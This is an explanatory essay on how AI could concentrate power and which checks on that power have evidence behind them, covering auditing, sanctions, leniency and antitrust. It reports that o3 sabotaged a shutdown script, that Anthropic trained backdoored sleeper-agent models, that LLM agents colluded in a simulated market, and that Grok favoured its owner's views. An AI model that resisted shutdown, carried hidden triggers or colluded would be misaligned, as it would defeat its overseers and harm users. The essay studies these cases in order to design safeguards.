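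*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. A country's institutions when the money arrives probably matter a great deal, which makes the years before mass automation important.

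A single company could in theory outgrow everyone else. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output, more than any company has today, and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce half of world output after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. If it grew by 10% a year, it would need about 70 years to reach half. For either to happen, no competitor could catch up during that time, and no government could tax the company heavily or break it up. Free AI models currently trail the best ones by only a few months.

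Mass automation hasn't happened either. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and nobody knows when or whether that will change. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests the answers depend heavily on the wording.

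### Losing control without a plot

In both of these scenarios someone gains power, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tries to take it.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative. AI could weaken the second reason through a series of sensible decisions. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that doesn't, and a firm that insists on human review of every decision is slower than one that trusts its software. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. After enough of these decisions, institutions would no longer need people, and voters and consumers would have less to bargain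 with.

People might not notice that they were losing economic influence, because they could be getting richer. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy. If it doubled while the economy grew 100-fold, it would be only 1.4% of the economy, and businesses would have little reason to care what consumers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worst case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live.

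A remedy for one loss can make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI profits to pay every citizen an income, people who lost their wages to AI can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their work or taxes.

This argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything institutions use them for, and on voters letting the change happen while their votes still count. The people who own AI systems also have an obvious reason to keep control of them. A citizen's own AI assistant might give her more influence than she has now, for example by reading a 2,000-page bill and telling her what it would cost her. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise it closely. This prediction may turn out to be true, but it depends on how well people will be able to check AI's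 work, which researchers are trying to improve.

### How long is permanent?

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, count a concentration of power as extreme only if a few people disempower the majority in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They list five ways it could become entrenched:

- A leader no longer needs an inner circle of generals and officials who might turn on him.
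- Ordinary people lose the leverage they had as workers, soldiers and customers.
- A lead in AI keeps growing, so no rival country or company can mount a challenge.
- AI systems go on enforcing a leader's values after he dies.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and can't switch them off.

Each would weaken something that has ended regimes in the past, but a regime can last a very long time without being permanent. A dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, that chance would rise to 78%. This would be a disaster for two generations, but the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be under 1%. For power to be permanent, the yearly risk would have to keep falling towards zero.

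An AI-run regime would also have its own weaknesses. The leader's heirs might fight over who gives the orders, and each might have AI systems to fight with. A system told to preserve a dead leader's values would face cases the leader never considered, and whoever decided those cases would hold real power, as in the inspector's incomplete contract.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three steps: delegating decisions to AI, losing meaningful influence, and losing every realistic way to get it back. It points out that evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. There is plenty of evidence that people are delegating work to AI, but so far nobody has shown that they can't take it back.

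### Whose interests do AI systems serve now?

Hidden loyalties are technically plausible because experiments show that developers can build concealed behaviour into a model and that it can be hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

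Whether researchers can find such behaviour depends on their access to the model. In 2025 another Anthropic team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four groups of researchers to discover it. Three groups succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only one that could send the model questions but couldn't examine its inner workings or training data. Customers and most governments have similarly limited access. These models served no particular person, and there is no public evidence that anyone has put a hidden loyalty into a widely used model.

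A model can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the model's visible instructions telling it to do so. He suspected that Grok did this because it could identify Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions. Users caught the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. They might never have noticed if the same bias had affected only the wording of its answers.

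Some biases favour AI-written text rather than any particular person. Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of products, research papers and films, with one of each pair described by a person and the other by an AI model. The language models picked the AI-described option more often than a small group of human judges did. The cause may simply be writing style. But if companies let AI choose suppliers or screen job applicants, people who write without AI could lose out, even if nobody intended it.

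Some developers have published rules against using their models to seize power. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic released in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have historically needed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says the company won't let anyone use them to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

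If the rules work, they restore some of the refusals that automation takes away. But anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, and the people best placed to retrain it are the developer's own staff or people who could give the developer orders. Anthropic also says its constitution doesn't fully cover some models it trains for specialised uses. The rules therefore protect better against customers than against the company's own leaders.

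### AI systems that gather power for themselves

In the cases so far, the AI serves somebody. Another worry is that an AI might gather money, computing power or influence for its own ends. Its owner would then lose power along with everyone else.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win if someone unplugs it, and more computing power would help it play better. His argument assumes that the system pursues its goal consistently and plans ahead.

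Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple version, an agent can go left and switch itself off, or go right and choose among three other outcomes. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, the best one lies to the right three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it lies there 99 times out of 100. Most goals are easier to reach with more options open, so an agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

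The theorem is correct, but it makes the strong assumption that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly and always takes the best action. It also takes "most goals" to mean most of all possible goals, as if a developer had picked one at random, while real developers try hard to train models that accept being switched off. Turner has since warned against applying results about perfect agents to trained AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the argument is conditional and doesn't show that every capable AI must seek power.

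Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have given mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they told models clearly that shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. The models in those tests may have been trying to finish the task rather than to survive.

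The two dangers also affect each other. Someone planning a coup with AI would have to give it weapons and remove the people who could stop it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotter would have given it the means to take over the country. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misaligned AI might deter some plotters. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human misuse and misaligned AI as separate pathways that may need different safeguards.

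### How one kind of power buys another

Concentrated power is more likely to last if its different forms support one another. A company can spend its profits on political influence, use that influence to get rules that keep out newcomers, and earn more profit as a result.

Whether this loop keeps growing or levels off depends on how much each round adds. Suppose a company makes an extra $100 million and spends $10 million of it on lobbying, and the resulting rules bring in another $50 million. If it keeps spending a tenth of each gain on lobbying, with the same rate of return, its gains will be $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, approaching a total of $200 million. If the first $10 million brought in $110 million instead, each gain would be bigger than the last, and the company's power would grow until something else stopped it.

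There is some evidence that the loop exists. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti reported in 2023 that Italian market leaders were more likely than their competitors to employ local politicians, but less likely to innovate. Nobody has measured how strong the loop is for AI companies. It probably weakens with each turn, because a company asks for the easiest favours first and its success attracts opponents. For example, Leading the Future put money into elections, and Public First responded with even more.

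Some pessimists argue that the law will arrive too late. In an invented example, a company controls 10% of an economy and its share doubles every two years. The public becomes alarmed in year 2, when the share reaches 20%, but a law takes four more years to pass. By then the company controls 80% and may be strong enough to ignore the law. If lobbying also removes nine-tenths of the law's effect, a law that should have cut the share by 20 percentage points cuts it by 2.

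Small changes give a very different result. If the share doubles every four years instead, or the law takes two years rather than four, the company has 40% when the law arrives. The European Union's data protection law took more than six years to go from proposal to enforcement, but in March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2 trillion pandemic relief package within two weeks of the president declaring an emergency. A simulation built on such numbers can show that delay matters, but it can't establish the year when it will be too late, because its author has to assume how fast companies grow, how soon voters react and how much lobbying achieves.

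### One developer or many?

If concentrated power is dangerous, it may seem obvious that more companies and countries should build advanced AI. There are serious arguments against this.

A developer without rivals doesn't need to skip safety tests to stay ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can move faster by taking less care, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams could make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helped a team more than skill did. 80,000 Hours adds that fewer developers would mean fewer chances for someone to misuse AI to make a biological weapon, and that a single dominant country would have no equal to fight a major war against.

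There are also two reasons to think concentrated power need not be cruel, which 80,000 Hours finds plausible but not very convincing. A completely secure ruler would have less reason to jail his critics, and AI might make everyone rich enough that he could afford to be generous. But a secure ruler would also have no reason to keep his promises, and people willing to seize power are probably worse than average. Even a kind ruler could make his moral blind spots permanent, as a Roman emperor might have done with slavery.

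The case for having many developers is that they can check one another. Customers can leave a company that slants its model's answers, and researchers at one developer can examine another's claims. Trying to narrow the field to one developer could also be dangerous, because a winner-take-all race gives each competitor more reason to cut corners or attack the others.

Whether having more AI developers makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the others can stop one that goes wrong. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance a year of doing something terrible, through malice or carelessness. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, as it might be with a biological weapon, the yearly risk is about 6% with three developers and 45% with thirty. If the others can contain a failure, as they might with a slanted chatbot or an attempted coup, a catastrophe happens only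 when all of them fail together. With three developers, the yearly chance of that is 0.0008%, but the real risk would be higher because developers copy one another's methods and would often fail in the same way.

Someone can therefore sensibly want few organisations to hold models that could help make a biological weapon, but many to supply the assistants that voters use. The number of developers also doesn't determine how many people control AI. A single project might answer to several governments that distrust one another, while five companies might each be controlled by a founder whom nobody can dismiss.

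## Which checks on concentrated power have been shown to work?

When one AI developer goes wrong, others can contain the damage only if somebody notices in time. Auditing is one way to notice, and it has the best evidence of any check because economists have tested audit reform in a randomised experiment. Evidence on other checks comes from simulations or past episodes, and a few are supported almost entirely by argument.

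### An audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. For most of them, a private audit firm visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm, so the auditor is in the same position as the boiler inspector.

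The scheme had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

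Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new rules lasted two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
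3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

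Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

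The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100. Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants that couldn't choose or pay them, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped.

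The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the pollution cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator responded with a closure warning or a power cut more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. An honest report probably changes a plant's behaviour only if the regulator is likely to act on it.

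Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The trial was also short, and plants might have learned to bribe the colleges over a longer period. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, compared with a rough estimate of $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

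### Who picks the AI auditor?

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). No developer has to hire one (sponsor's press release, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The agency that would run the registry estimated in 2025 that an earlier draft would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025)).

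Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators, with access like that of their own employees.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | The plant; the regulator can withdraw its certificate | The regulator gets the readings |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A common fund | Not the plant | The regulator gets the readings, and a fifth are re-checked |
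| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | The developer; the state can withdraw recognition | The state gets the auditor's methods and changes in its funding |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer | The developer, under its contract | Whatever the contract allows |

California's system looks more like Gujarat's ordinary audits than like the trial. SB 813 bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on their findings, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope that the developer will hire it again. The state can withdraw recognition from a dishonest auditor, as Gujarat's regulator could, but nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests, so dishonesty may be hard to discover. The auditor's annual report to the state must describe its methods but not its results.

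Embedded evaluators could see much more than an occasional auditor can, including models that a developer uses only internally. But an evaluator such as Accenture, which reportedly earns about $200 million a year from Anthropic, could lose a lot of income by upsetting its client. The White House accord also promises outside audits, but it is voluntary.

AI companies could copy the Gujarat reform by paying into a common fund. A public body would then assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. There are several difficulties:

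- **Measurement.** Two teams can sample the same waste pipe with the same equipment. Two competent teams testing whether a model would help someone seize power might honestly disagree. Paying them to agree could push them towards the same easy tests.
- **Numbers.** There are only a few leading developers and few evaluators able to test their models, so random assignment offers little variety.
- **Learning time.** An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.
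- **Consequences.** Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. US regulators have little comparable power over an unsafe model.

The case for leaving more of this to private organisations is that governments are slow and lack expertise. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed that governments authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Several bodies could try different standards and update them faster than a legislature could. The government could withdraw a careless body's authority.

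Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose one certifier fails three of every ten models and another passes them all. If both give the same legal protection, a developer in a hurry will go to the second. The government may not notice, because the records of a certifier that passes everything look the same as those of a strict one whose clients are all careful.

SB 813 offers developers much less than Ball proposed, because an audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. This makes a lenient audit less valuable to developers, but it also gives them less reason to be audited at all. The law requires the working groups that advise on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who know the systems best but whose employers gain most from weak standards.

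Auditing can stay private without companies choosing their own auditors. In the Gujarat trial, private firms still did the audits, but the plants no longer chose or paid them, and somebody checked their work.

### A written ban and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether written rules or penalties would stop AI agents from colluding in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. In each round they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by splitting the products between them, which would give each firm a monopoly on one.

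The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a program monitored the market and penalised firms that seemed to be dividing it. The program began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend the firm as a last step. Firms that went back to competing could earn relief from the penalties.

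The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing each run with the outcome they calculated for independent firms. They compared how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If two independent firms would split a product evenly, the baseline HHI is 5,000. A 90–10 split gives 8,200, which is 64% higher and counts as strong collusion. A 95–5 split gives 9,050, which is 81% higher and counts as severe.

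| | No rules | Written ban | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents didn't simply obey from the start.

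Sanctions can deter an agent that only maximises profit, as fines can deter companies, if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. A ban without a penalty doesn't reduce what the agent gains by breaking it.

However, the program penalised specialisation and concentration, which the collusion scale also measures. The result shows that agents avoid a pattern when it costs them money, but they might collude in another way. If each firm made the same small amount of both products, prices would be high and the scale would show no collusion. The program also checked for suspiciously similar output, so it might have caught this, but the published scores would not reveal it. Total profit fell by 16% under sanctions, but the fines themselves may account for part of the fall, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

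Enforcement was also much easier than in a real market. There were only two firms, with no new competitors and no private messages, and the program had access to both firms' output. A competition authority usually can't calculate what independent firms would have done, and a firm it accuses can hire lawyers to defend itself. The trial is good evidence that a written instruction alone is a weak check on these models, but much weaker evidence that monitored sanctions would work outside a simulation.

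### Letting the first cartel member off

An authority that can't watch a whole market can try to get one of the colluding firms to talk. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. The United States made this automatic in 1993 for firms that come forward before an investigation begins and meet certain conditions.

Suppose two firms can each expect another $30 million from their cartel. If neither confesses, there is a 10% chance that the authorities will fine each firm $100 million, so silence is worth $30 million − $10 million = $20 million. But if one confesses, the other pays the full $100 million. If a firm puts the chance that its partner will confess at *q*, silence pays only when

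20 × (1 − *q*) > 100 × *q*, or *q* < 1/6.

Each firm should therefore confess if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. The programme works partly by making cartel members distrust one another.

Nobody can count secret cartels, so economists infer leniency's effect from the ones that authorities discover. Nathan Miller found in 2009 that US discoveries rose soon after the 1993 change and then fell below their earlier level, as we would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. His model implied that cartels became 59% less likely to form and 62% more likely to be caught. But fewer discoveries could also mean that cartels got better at hiding, and the percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the European Union's 1996 programme found that the programme helped investigators, but found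 no clear sign that it deterred cartels.

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe cartels that would stay hidden in real markets. Maria Bigoni and colleagues reported in 2012 that leniency stopped some groups of players from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. When players could also earn a reward for reporting a cartel, prices fell to the competitive level. Players in a laboratory risk much less than real executives do, so the experiment is better evidence of how leniency and rewards work than of how large their effects are.

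Leniency for firms that confess also works only if someone at the firm knows about the collusion. If two firms' pricing programs have learned to keep prices high, the firms may not know there is anything to confess.

### Opening Bell's patents

Breaking up collusion doesn't help if one company controls a technology that everyone else needs. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell had to license almost 8,000 existing patents, including patents on the transistor, without charging royalties. The settlement also kept Bell out of most business beyond telecommunications.

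Martin Watzinger and colleagues counted the later patents that cited Bell's patents and compared them with those that cited similar patents owned by others. In a 2017 version of their study, the settlement increased citations to Bell's patents by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. Citations are an imperfect measure of later invention because many patents never lead to a useful product.

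The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor with free patents had few customers to sell to. Bell's exclusion from other industries may explain part of the increase in those industries, because small companies could use its inventions without fearing that it would compete with them. The effect of this exclusion can't be separated from the effect of Bell's control of the network by studying one settlement. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that US telecommunications patents rose by 19% after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, which fits the idea that Bell's control of the network had held competitors back.

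A court that ordered an AI developer to share its technology could face the same problem. A newcomer with a free copy of a leading model would still need chips to run it and a way to reach customers. Sharing would also be risky if the model could help someone make a weapon, because a court can't easily take a copy back.

### Checks that still need a test

**Public computing capacity** would give universities and small companies an alternative to renting computers from the largest technology companies. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a national research resource, which it estimated would cost $2.6 billion over six years. If training costs have kept rising at the rate Korinek and Vipra cited, the computing power for one leading model in 2026 would cost more than that. Public computers on this scale could help academics check companies' claims, but they would not produce a competitor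 to the biggest developers. Much of the money would also go to the dominant chipmakers, and officials would gain the power to decide whose research went ahead. No study has shown that public computing capacity reduces concentration.

Some evidence for **whistleblower protection** comes from other industries. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and reported in 2010 that employees had exposed 17% of them. In health care the share was 41%, compared with 14% elsewhere. One likely reason is that people who expose fraud against government health programmes can receive part of the money recovered. Most employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or been moved to other duties.

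California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. This protection costs the state little, but it doesn't make up for a lost career. A reward might, but a warning that prevents an accident doesn't recover any money to pay the reward from, so somebody would have to finance a separate fund. Rewards would also attract some false reports, which take time to investigate. If AI agents take over more of the work inside an AI developer, fewer employees will see anything to report.

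**Separation of powers among AI agents** would stop any one agent from carrying out an important action alone. For example, one agent might propose a payment, a second might check it and a third might send it. Each would have access only to what its job requires. Pierucci and colleagues recommend giving AI agents defined roles under outside rules, but the market trial tested monitoring and sanctions rather than separation of powers.

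The main drawbacks are extra computing and delay. If two more agents handle every action, and each uses as much computing power as the first, total computing use triples. If only 5% of actions need these checks, it rises by 10%, but somebody has to decide which actions those are. The checks would also fail if the agents shared a blind spot or colluded, and METR has already reported unsanctioned coordination between agents.

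Even if the agents checked one another perfectly, they might not restrain their owner. A government's separation of powers works because the president can't appoint and dismiss every judge at will. But a company that runs all three agents can quickly rewrite their instructions, unless an outsider controls one of them.
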